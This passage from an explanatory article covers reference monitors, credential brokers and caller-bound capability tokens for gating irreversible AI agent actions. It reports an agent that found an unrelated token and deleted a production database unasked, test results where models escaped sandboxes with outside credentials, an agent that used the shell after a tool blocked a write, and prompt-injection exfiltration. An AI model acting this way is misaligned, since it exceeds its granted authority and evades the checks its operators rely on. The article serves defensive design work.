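# Runtime monitors and reference monitors for authorising irreversible actions by AI agents

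## What a reference monitor is, and why irreversible agent actions need one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents can send payments, delete databases and deploy code. A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource before the attempt takes effect. The programs it controls cannot bypass or alter it, and it is simple enough for people to verify. The idea comes from military computing in the early 1970s. Security researchers have returned to it because agents now hold credentials for services where one mistaken request can do irreversible damage.

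### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database to one such request on 24 April 2026. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an API token (a string that proves a program may use a service) in a file unrelated to the task and used it to tell Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live data and, by Crane's account, the backups too.

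PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's API required no confirmation and did not distinguish staging from production. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's permissions. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that already existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that this token had the widest scope of all. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the API did not. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

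Early reports of the loss are out of date. Crane first posted that the newest usable backup was three months old, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the recent months. Within days, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive confirming the recovery, which took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Recovery was possible only because Railway still held backups, which looked unavailable in its interface after the deletion and which its documentation gave customers no reason to count on.

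*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) attributes the failure to a gap between what PocketOS apparently permitted (leaving production alone) and what the credential allowed (deleting it in one call). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated exploits, similarly attributes the harm from agent failures in general to the model's behaviour in combination with credentials, tool access and delegated authority. A better model might make the mistaken call less often, but closing the gap requires changing how the system handles that call.

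### From a proposed call to a lasting effect

A language model alone changes nothing in the world. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next token. The software around the model, often called the harness, carries out actions.

Suppose a company tells an agent to make a single $500 payment to a supplier, Harlow Paper. The model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation (pay) and its arguments (Harlow's account, 500 dollars). The harness converts the call into a request and sends it to a payment provider. The provider moves the money and returns a reply. The harness passes the reply to the model as text, and the model writes its next call.

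The sink is the service that makes the effect lasting. Here it is the payment provider, and for PocketOS it was Railway. The commit point is the last moment when the sink can still withhold the effect. Many designs also include a broker, which holds the real credentials and makes calls on the agent's behalf once the monitor allows them. The agent can then request a payment without having the key to the payment account. PocketOS had no broker, and its token was in a file the agent could read.

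The commit point can pass sooner than a designer expects. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a database tool whose updates became permanent before the tool returned its reply, so a later ROLLBACK, the standard command for cancelling a transaction, had no open transaction to cancel. A sink can also move its commit point later, as Railway did after the incident. Deletions through its programming interface now wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard.

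### Which actions can be taken back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives formal definitions. An action *a* is reversible if some action *a*⁻¹ exists such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which means that running *a* and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring the world to an acceptable state. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensating is prohibitive. The scheme follows the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. *Task-State Governance* (2026) offers everyday cases: clearing a draft text field is reversible, a mistaken notification is compensable by a cancellation message, and a completed financial settlement is irreversible.

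Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the prior state in full, the party responsible for the action must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They use these conditions to define five classes, each with a suggested policy for agents.

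| Class in Waghmare and Sufi | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
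| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action can't be classed as reversible just because it has an undo command. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a snapshot after a second person had edited it, this erased the second person's work in every trial. In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, the documented undo for a commit brought back the files but lost the record of a merge in progress. Their registry labels 115 of 536 agent tools as irreversible, but that count is rough. The labels are drafts, and when a co-author rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the registry. Where they differed, the co-author mostly chose a more severe class.

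The $500 payment shows why it can be hard to classify an action as reversible or irreversible. Harlow Paper could send the money back, but the payer cannot make it do so. If the account belongs to a fraudster, the money will not be returned. It is sensible to design for that case and treat a settled payment as irreversible.

That choice determines what kind of safeguard can work. Monitoring may be enough for a reversible action, because someone can restore the old state after an alarm. An alarm after an irreversible action may help stop the next one or establish who was responsible, but it cannot recover the first $500. No person reading a log would have interrupted a nine-second deletion. An irreversible action therefore needs a check that finishes before the commit point and can block the action.

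### Anderson's three requirements

The US Air Force faced a related problem in 1972, when it wanted to run classified and unclassified work on one shared computer for users with different levels of clearance. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that worried instead about malicious users who had legitimate accounts and could run their own programs.

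The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson represented this list as a matrix, borrowed from Graham and Denning, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file or device). The cell *M*[*s*, *o*] contains the set of operations that subject *s* may perform on object *o*, and the monitor allows operation *p* only when *p* ∈ *M*[*s*, *o*].

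Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely, because otherwise nobody could certify that it meets the other two. Anderson then applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system's supervisor ran on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor did not qualify as the monitor either. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

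Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for designing such mechanisms, three of which bear directly on agents. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. The result of an earlier check should rarely be reused, because the authority behind it may have changed. Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job needs. A domain-management token that can delete databases plainly violates this principle. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing whatever no rule permits. The reason is that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

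### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a monitor

The PocketOS agent's instructions included a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. As quoted, the rule covers Git commands, and the setup left the model to interpret whether it also covered deleting a storage volume. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain, and it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, since a model will write a plausible explanation on request.

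Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that rules in a prompt satisfy none of Anderson's requirements. Nothing forces each tool call to be checked against a rule, because the harness can execute the call whether or not the model took the rule into account. The rule is not tamper-proof, because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as web pages, files and tool results, any of which may contain contrary instructions. The model can also lose the rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent deleted a user's emails without approval. The user attributed the deletion to the agent losing her instruction to wait when it summarised its conversation history. The verification requirement also fails, because nobody can test a large neural network on every text it might read.

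Instructions change agents' behaviour, often for the better. When Li and colleagues gave an agent the chance to overwrite somebody else's edit, the model preserved the edit in all 99 valid runs, usually with no mechanism forcing it to. That may be good enough for a minor, reversible action, but it leaves the outcome of an irreversible one dependent on how the model tends to behave.

Moving the rule into code is necessary but not sufficient. In the same set of experiments, the file tool of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, blocked writes outside its assigned folder. The model still wrote the file in all five runs by using the general command line, which had no such check. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. Removing such unchecked paths depends on where the monitor is placed.

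### Identity, authority and approval

Anderson's concept assumes that the system has already authenticated the requester, meaning that it has established who is asking. Authorisation grants a general power, such as permission for the purchasing agent to pay suppliers. Approval is a narrower decision, usually made by a person, that one particular action should go ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes a forerunner of approval called the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

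Railway's interface authenticated the PocketOS token, which had permission to delete volumes, so the request was valid under the interface's rules. There was no step where anyone could approve or refuse the deletion.

For the $500 payment, suppose that a finance manager has looked at Harlow's invoice and approved it. A monitor whose only rule is that the purchasing agent may pay suppliers would still let through every one of these failures:

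- Another program has copied the agent's credential and sends the request in its place.
- The manager approved a payment to Harlow's account, but the call that reaches the provider carries a different account number, taken from a forged invoice.
- The provider pays, its reply gets lost on the network, and the harness sends the request again. Harlow receives $1,000.
- The manager withdraws the approval at noon, and the agent, which received it at eleven, pays at one.
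- The request stays exactly as the manager approved it, but a colleague has meanwhile settled the same invoice by cheque.

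## How calls are forced through the monitor

A monitor can catch these failures only if the payment request passes through it. Designers can arrange this by giving the payment key to a broker instead of the agent.

### One payment through the broker

When the model writes its call to pay Harlow Paper $500, the broker's software receives the call in place of the payment provider.

The monitor then looks up the tool's schema, the definition that lists its name and arguments. Many agents get these definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anyone can host an MCP server, so a server's owner could change a tool after the company has reviewed it. The Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), from Chinaei's *Causality Laundering* (2026), computes each schema's hash, a short string that changes if the schema does, at first use and blocks later calls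 if the hash differs. This catches later changes, but not a definition that was malicious from the start. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, in public preview as of April 2026, scans definitions for hidden instructions and lookalike names before the model reads them.

Next, the monitor classifies the effect. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a short vocabulary of operations that separates file writes the system can roll back from those it cannot. The class depends on the route a call takes, so a write counts as reversible only if it goes through a buffer that can discard the change. A payment provider offers the company no such buffer, so paying is irreversible.

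The monitor can now allow the call, deny it or ask a person. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for this kind of product, also lets the monitor change the call's arguments before it proceeds, or hold the call until missing information arrives.

If the monitor allows the payment, the broker attaches the key and sends the request. The key never enters the model's context or the agent's process. Errico recommends issuing a separate short-lived credential for each action, limited to that type of operation, so that a credential for reading cannot be used to write.

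Finally, the system writes a receipt, even for a denied call. Under Errico's specification, the receipt records the arguments, the identities involved, the decision and its reason, any approval and the outcome, with a signature that an auditor can verify offline.

Metere condenses this sequence into four states: request, decide, execute and audit. In that paper, "broker" means the component that approves or denies, which may be a person, a policy file or a remote service, and the surrounding runtime performs the action. The runtime logs the request, the decision, and either a successful execution or an error, all under one identifier. An auditor can then test whether

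*D* = *S*,

where *D* is the collection of changes that actually occurred and *S* is the collection of actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. Each entry consists of an operation and its target, and duplicates count. An extra entry in *D* suggests that something bypassed the gate. An extra entry in *S* suggests a forged record or an action that silently failed.

In 27,000 simulated runs, this test caught every fault that Metere injected and raised no false alarms. That mainly confirms that the software performs the comparison correctly, because the injected faults were the four kinds that the test detects by definition. The test also ignores amounts, so a payment of $5,000 to Harlow would match a log entry for $500. The comparison happens after the run, so it can expose an unauthorised payment but cannot stop one.

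### Where the monitor can stand

All of this protects only the calls that reach the monitor. The table compares four places to put it, drawing largely on Errico's analysis.

| Placement | Information available to the monitor | Paths that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the agent's process | The call, the user's request, the conversation and the agent's memory | Code that calls a tool directly; tools that developers add without a hook |
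| Proxy for tool traffic | Calls and results that use the tool protocol | Direct web requests, database connections, shell commands |
| Separate gateway backed by network rules | The same as a proxy, for every agent behind it | Local files and commands; any outside service the network rules still permit |
| The sink | Every request to that service, but only what the request contains | Another service with the same effect; an interface of the sink that lacks the check |

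AEGIS (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines a hook with a separate decision server. The hook modifies the libraries that agents use to communicate with models. When a model's reply contains a tool call, the hook suspends the agent and sends the call to the server, which compares the arguments with 22 patterns of known attacks and then applies the company's rules. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is small compared with the seconds a model can take to respond.

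The perfect score is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because Yuan and colleagues drew the 48 attacks from documented techniques in much the same categories as the patterns. A payment to a fraudster's account may contain no suspicious pattern, in which case AEGIS would stop it only if the company had written a rule naming the permitted account. Yuan and colleagues also state that AEGIS does not defend against calls made outside the modified libraries. An agent with a command line can make such a call with one line of code.

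ARM is a proxy that runs in its own process, and the agent connects to it instead of to the tool servers. Both calls and results pass through ARM, so it can trace where an argument came from. If Harlow's account number came from an email that the operator has marked as untrusted, the payment inherits the email's low trust and ARM blocks it. Chinaei tested three attacks. ARM blocked all three, taking under a millisecond for each decision, while a simpler version missed them. In one attack, the monitor refuses to let the agent read a password file, and the agent infers from the refusal that the file exists and emails this to an outsider. ARM stops this by treating the next call after any refusal as suspect, so it will also block harmless calls. Three hand-built scenarios can't show how often that would happen in ordinary use. Chinaei acknowledges that complete mediation depends on the operator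 routing all tool calls through the proxy, which the code cannot guarantee.

A proxy or gateway (the terms overlap in practice) can force calls through the monitor only if the network leaves the agent no other route. In Errico's gateway design, the operator configures the network so that software on the agent's side cannot route tool traffic around the gateway. Microsoft's toolkit can fill this role. It checks each call against written rules in under a millisecond, but does not yet detect when individually harmless calls are damaging together. Microsoft also lists unregistered tool servers, which operators may not know their agents are using, among the risks that the toolkit covers only partly. In Microsoft's own test of 60 prompts, agents with only written safety instructions had a policy violation rate of 26.67%. This is evidence against relying on instructions, but does not measure how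 well the toolkit blocks attacks.

Checks at the sink are the hardest to bypass, but the sink often has the least information. The payment provider receives every request to move money through it, whether from the broker or from a script with a stolen key. It doesn't receive the invoice or the manager's reasons unless someone sends them. The sink also usually belongs to another company, so the customer can use only the checks that company offers. Those checks may not cover every route. Railway, for example, delayed deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through its API.

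Errico also considers a monitor in the operating system's kernel, which intercepts a program's requests to open files or network connections. This design is the hardest to evade, but it can't distinguish a $500 payment from a $5,000 one when the request is encrypted. Errico therefore recommends it only as a backstop.

### Keeping the credential out of reach

A hook, proxy or gateway checks only the calls sent through it, and an agent with a credential for the payment provider can bypass it. The provider accepts requests that carry a valid key, whether or not they came from the broker. If a copy of the key is in a file, log or setting that the agent can read, the agent can send the payment itself. The monitor never receives that call, so its rules can't block the payment, however good they are. The PocketOS agent was able to delete a database this way, using a token from an unrelated file.

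Anthropic has measured how readily its models take such paths. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program. The models could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. These are the shares of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

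| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where agents can usually finish a task without escaping. The low figure for Mythos 5.2 could also understate how often it would escape outside tests. Help Net Security reports that it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. The improvement is still large, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is about 56, and one unauthorised payment is enough to lose the money. It is safer to ensure the agent has no usable key to find.

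The broker should run under a separate account, and the key should stay out of the agent's files, settings and tool results. The operator has to search for old copies, since a forgotten token still works. The broker must also be able to identify its caller, because any program that can contact it could otherwise request a payment.

### When the monitor cannot decide

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or lack a fact that a rule requires. A fail-closed design blocks the call in these cases, and a fail-open design lets it proceed. Failing open makes little sense for irreversible actions, because anyone who could crash the monitor could then get any payment through.

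Errico's specification requires that a conforming system have no mode that skips the policy check. The system denies held calls when they time out, and it denies new calls if too many are on hold. The specification is not entirely consistent, since it describes failing open as an option for in-process hooks, though one that operators should avoid. Metere is stricter, saying that the system should deny every irreversible action if the operator has not configured an approver, and that no setting may switch the gate off. Yuan and colleagues apply the same principle to input that AEGIS cannot fully read. AEGIS examines arguments nested up to 32 levels deep, so when they hid an attack at level 50, it flagged the call as suspicious.

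When every call must pass through the monitor, calls fail whenever the monitor is down. Suppose that the monitor and the payment provider each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Payments then succeed about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), and the monitor adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year. At AEGIS's false-alarm rate of 1.2%, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would also have about 12 of them wrongly stopped. An attacker can also try to disrupt the company by overloading the monitor, a threat that Errico leaves to ordinary measures such as backup servers.

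For the Harlow payment, this is usually a good trade, because a late payment costs less than a lost one. The trade is different for an agent that disables stolen passwords, because a blocked call may let an intruder continue. A company can prepare for such cases by giving a person a separate way to act, which doesn't weaken the monitor. If the monitor is down, the finance manager can still pay Harlow through the bank's website.

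### What a proof about the monitor covers

Anderson's third requirement was that analysts be able to verify the monitor. ARM's enforcement code is easier to verify because it is short, at about 910 lines of Python. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, go further and prove properties of their monitor in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Python code passes each proposed call to a compiled Lean core, which decides whether to allow it before Python runs the tool.

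A permission in Agenra has five parts: an action *α*, a set of resources *R*, the argument names *K* that a call may use, a condition *χ* on the arguments' values, and a quota *m*. A request for action *α*′ on resource *r* with arguments *x* matches the permission when

*α*′ = *α*, *r* ∈ *R*, keys(*x*) ⊆ *K*, and *χ*(*x*) is true.

For the Harlow payment, *α* would be "pay", *R* would contain only Harlow's account, *χ* would require the amount to be $500, and *m* would be 1. The core allows a call only if it matches an entry with unused quota on both the user's list and the application's list. It deducts the quota before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails, so an attempt counts even when its outcome is unknown.

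Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no sequence of calls can exceed a finite quota. When the application requires approval, they also prove that each call the core releases has used up an approval for those exact arguments. The proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that every relevant call goes through the monitor. The operator still has to secure this second condition, complete mediation, by other means.

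The application must also describe its tools correctly. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool with fewer effects than it really had, the monitor let through an undeclared deletion. If the application takes Harlow's account number from a supplier directory that an attacker has altered, the core will enforce the wrong number. The proof does not cover the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools, or protection against an agent that can run arbitrary Python in the same process.

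Formal checking is particularly useful when someone edits a policy, because edits can have surprising consequences. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and the next allows a single deletion of file A. An administrator then widens the first to cover either file. An agent that deletes A now uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, although it can delete A again. Agenra certifies an edit only if every sequence of calls that worked before still works. Of 51 edits the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30. A certified edit may still be unsafe. For example, raising the Harlow quota from one to two would break no existing workflow, but it would permit a second $500 payment.

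The trials with real agents are stronger evidence for checking calls than for proofs. Planted instructions made a Qwen model send a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs without a guard, and in none with Agenra in place. A guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand did equally well. Qwen completed only 5 of its 20 assigned tasks under attack, with or without a guard.

### Calls that cannot be written

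Agenra lets an agent propose a forbidden call and then refuses it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a tool without the right permission cannot contain the call. The harness is written in Lean, and every operation that touches files, processes or the network takes a capability token as an argument. When an agent starts, the harness creates tokens only for the powers that agent has been granted. Only the module that defines a type of token can create one. A tool that tries to make a network request without a network token doesn't compile, because the request is missing a required argument.

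The model's list of tools includes only those that its tokens cover, so a malicious web page cannot persuade it to use a forbidden tool. Each operation also checks the token's limits at run time, for example whether a web address belongs to a permitted host. L3M encourages agents to write their own tools, and this design suits such agents. A new program's type lists the powers it needs, and the program can use only tokens that its author already holds.

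This approach gives only limited control over payments. L3M's network token restricts which hosts a tool may contact, but if the payment provider is one of them, the token would allow a request for $5,000 as well as one for $500. By default, L3M also skips review of an irreversible action when a token restricts its reach, because a human approved that reach in advance. That is reasonable for fetching a web page, but for payments it is a much weaker check than having a manager approve one amount to one supplier.

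Eisenach and colleagues say that their proofs cover only individual checks. They argue, but do not prove, that the checks are secure together. They rely on a compile-time check to prevent code from forging tokens, and their design also trusts the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs. If a human grants an agent an unrestricted command line, the confinement argument no longer applies.

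L3M's tokens also don't work outside the harness. External services still require an ordinary credential, and for Amazon's cloud services, L3M returns the credential's value to the tool that requested it. If an agent can read the credential, it can copy it into a file and publish it, and L3M then can't control who uses it.

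## Capabilities that only the intended caller can use

A leaked credential does more harm if the service accepts it from anyone who sends it. A capability is an unforgeable token or handle that permits specified operations on a specified resource. It is caller-bound if only the agent, session or process it was issued to can use it, so a stolen copy is useless.

### Access lists and capabilities

A system can store Anderson's matrix of permissions by column or by row. An access list is one column, kept with the resource. For example, the payment account might have a list of the agents that may pay from it. Capabilities store the matrix by row, so each agent holds its own permissions. The purchasing agent holds a token for paying from that account and presents it with each request.

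In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) prefer capabilities to access lists because agents may be short-lived and often pass work to one another. With access lists, every service would need a new entry for each agent. Capabilities also help with an older problem, in which a program uses its own authority to act for someone who lacks it.

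### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

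The operating system checked the request and found that the compiler was entitled to write there. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which it was using. Blocking the billing file by name would not have protected the other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

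In Hardy's solution, the customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who has no right to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler uses a separate capability to write its statistics.

A purchasing agent with general authority to pay suppliers is in the compiler's position when it reads an invoice. If the invoice is forged, the agent can use the company's authority to pay the account the forger chose. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent has but don't check whether the values in each call are authorised, though developers can add such checks. In a demonstration with a mock payment service, LangChain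 carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic's monitor, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list of permitted accounts.

Models vary widely in how often they make such a call. Mellafe Zuvic reports that, in a related test of 27 models, cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average, and flagship models in 19%.

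A capability protects the Harlow payment only if it is limited to Harlow's known account. The agent then has no authority to pay any other account number printed on a forged invoice. A capability that covered payments to any supplier would still let a forged invoice direct the agent to a fraudster's account.

### What a copied token permits

Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program access a user's account at another service. OAuth programs often use bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. If the token for the Harlow payment ends up in a log, anyone who reads the log can make payments until the token expires or someone revokes it.

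Thieves have used copied tokens on a large scale. In August 2025, a group stole OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent, and used them to export data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the thefts ran from 8 to at least 18 August, and that Drift's owner and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The thieves also searched the exported data for more credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In June 2026, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, an intruder entered the systems of Klue, a business software company, and stole its customers' tokens for Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other services.

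A stolen token can also harm a company that never bought the product the token came from. Context.ai, maker of an AI office tool, reported in its *Security Update* that an intruder appeared to have used a stolen token to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the tool with a work account. Vercel (2026) found that the intruder took over that employee's account, moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some of its customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys.

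### A key that stays with the caller

One way to bind a token to its caller is to require a signature that only the caller's software can make. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard for this. The software creates a matching pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key. The server ties the token it issues to the public key.

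The software uses the private key to sign a short proof for each request. The proof contains the request's web address and method (such as POST), the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service refuses the request if the signature does not match the public key tied to the token, so a thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof.

In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock gives the private key to the harness and never to the model, so a malicious web page can't get the model to reveal it. Subramanian and Sengupta similarly propose keeping the keys in a separate "wallet" process. A service can also send the agent a random string to sign and return.

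One limit of DPoP for payments is that the proof does not cover the request body, where the amount and destination would usually be. An encrypted connection prevents outsiders from changing the body in transit, but the harness must still send exactly the request that it checked.

Second, an intruder who can run code inside the caller's software can get it to sign new requests, even if the key can't be copied. An insider can also prepare proofs with future dates, as in Fett and colleagues' example of a bank employee who creates proofs at work and uses them later on another machine. The service can block proofs prepared in advance by requiring each one to include an unpredictable value that the service has recently issued.

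Klue's intruder was inside the system that stored the tokens, so proof of possession would have made the copied tokens useless elsewhere only if Klue had kept the private keys where the intruder couldn't get them.

### A table that names the holder

The other way to bind a capability is for the monitor to keep a table. The agent receives a handle that identifies one entry in the table, and the entry records the holder and what the holder may do. When a call arrives, the monitor identifies the caller, looks up the handle and refuses the call if the caller is not the holder. Portico, a monitor for coding agents described in *Lingering Authority* (2026), keeps such records on the server and ties each handle to one task, resource, privilege and effect.

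With a table, agents don't each need their own key, and the monitor can change an entry immediately. But the table only helps where that monitor checks the call. An outside payment provider can't read the table, though it could verify a signature. A company can therefore use a table for calls from its agents to the broker and, if the provider supports it, proof of possession for calls from the broker to the provider.

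### AgentCap's token

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine signed tokens with records kept by the monitor. For each call that the model proposes, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool. The token has 13 fields:

*τ* = ⟨*j*, *u*, *a*, *r*, *i*, *s*, *θ*, *q*, *e*, *b*, *P*, *G*, *ρ*⟩

The table shows how they might look for the Harlow payment, using the limits in AgentCap's example policy for bank transfers.

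| Field | Meaning | Harlow payment |
|---|---|---|
| *j* | Token's identifier | A unique number |
| *u* | Agent that may use it | The purchasing agent |
| *a* | Action | Write |
| *r* | Resource | Transfers from the company's bank account |
| *i* | Declared intent | Pay a bill |
| *s* | Session | The session handling Harlow's invoice |
| *θ* | Agent's trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| *q* | Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
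| *e* | Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| *b* | Number of calls allowed | 1 |
| *P* | Capabilities the agent must already hold | Reading the balance |
| *G* | Groups that restrict which capabilities it may combine | Financial writes |
| *ρ* | Reference to the audit record | The record of this decision |

The declared intent only restricts the token to a purpose that the policy permits. It is not evidence of what the payment is really for, because the model supplies it.

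The trust score falls by 30% after each anomaly, including a refused call, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for transfers, and new agents start at 0.8 by default. One refusal would lower a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could make a transfer. This contains a compromised agent quickly, but it could also stop payments after a harmless mistake.

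The token has no field for the recipient or the amount. Like Chinaei's ARM, the policy engine checks where the account number came from, and it issues no token if the only source was untrusted. But the fields in the table would also fit a $5,000 transfer, so AgentCap depends on the software between the agent and the gateway to send the same call that the engine checked.

The policy engine signs the token. Anyone with the engine's public key can then confirm offline that the engine issued it and that nobody has altered it. The signature can't reflect anything that happens later, so the gateway has to make several checks when the call arrives:

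- Has the token expired, or has someone revoked it?
- How many of the allowed calls remain? The token contains only the initial number, so it looks the same after use.
- Is the caller the agent in field *u*? A stolen copy contains the same name and the same valid signature.
- Do the requested action and resource match the token?

In DPoP, the caller signs every request. In AgentCap, the issuer signs the original token, so the signature can't show who is presenting the token. The token is bound to a caller only because the gateway compares field *u* with the caller, which works only if the gateway can reliably tell agents apart.

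### Delegating the payment

An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent. The new token must be no more powerful than the one it comes from, a property called attenuation. In AgentCap, a child token *τ*′ is valid under its parent *τ* only if

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, and *d*′ < *d*,

where *d* is the number of further delegations allowed. The action and resource stay the same, the child gets no more calls and no later expiry, and the remaining depth must shrink, so every chain of delegations eventually ends.

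Suppose the purchasing agent delegates the Harlow payment to a payments agent, which then tries to delegate it to a banking agent. All three tokens have the same action and resource.

| Holder | Calls allowed | Expiry | Remaining depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 1 | 10:00:30 | 2 | Issued by the policy engine |
| Payments agent | 1 | 10:00:20 | 1 | Valid |
| Banking agent | 1 | 10:00:25 | 0 | Rejected |

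The banking agent's token breaks the rule because it would expire five seconds after its immediate parent, although still before the original. It would be valid if it expired at 10:00:20 or earlier. Each agent signs the token it passes on. The gateway checks the signature, limits and revocation status at every step back to the original token, then checks the policy engine's signature on the original.

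Attenuation alone limits the size of each grant but not their total. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a travel agent with a $5,000 budget that gives a flight-booking agent $1,500. Four such grants would each be smaller than the budget but would total $6,000. Likewise, if the purchasing agent gave two agents one call each, Harlow could receive $1,000. To prevent this, the gateway has to count all the children's calls against the parent's limit.

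### DelegateGuard's four operations

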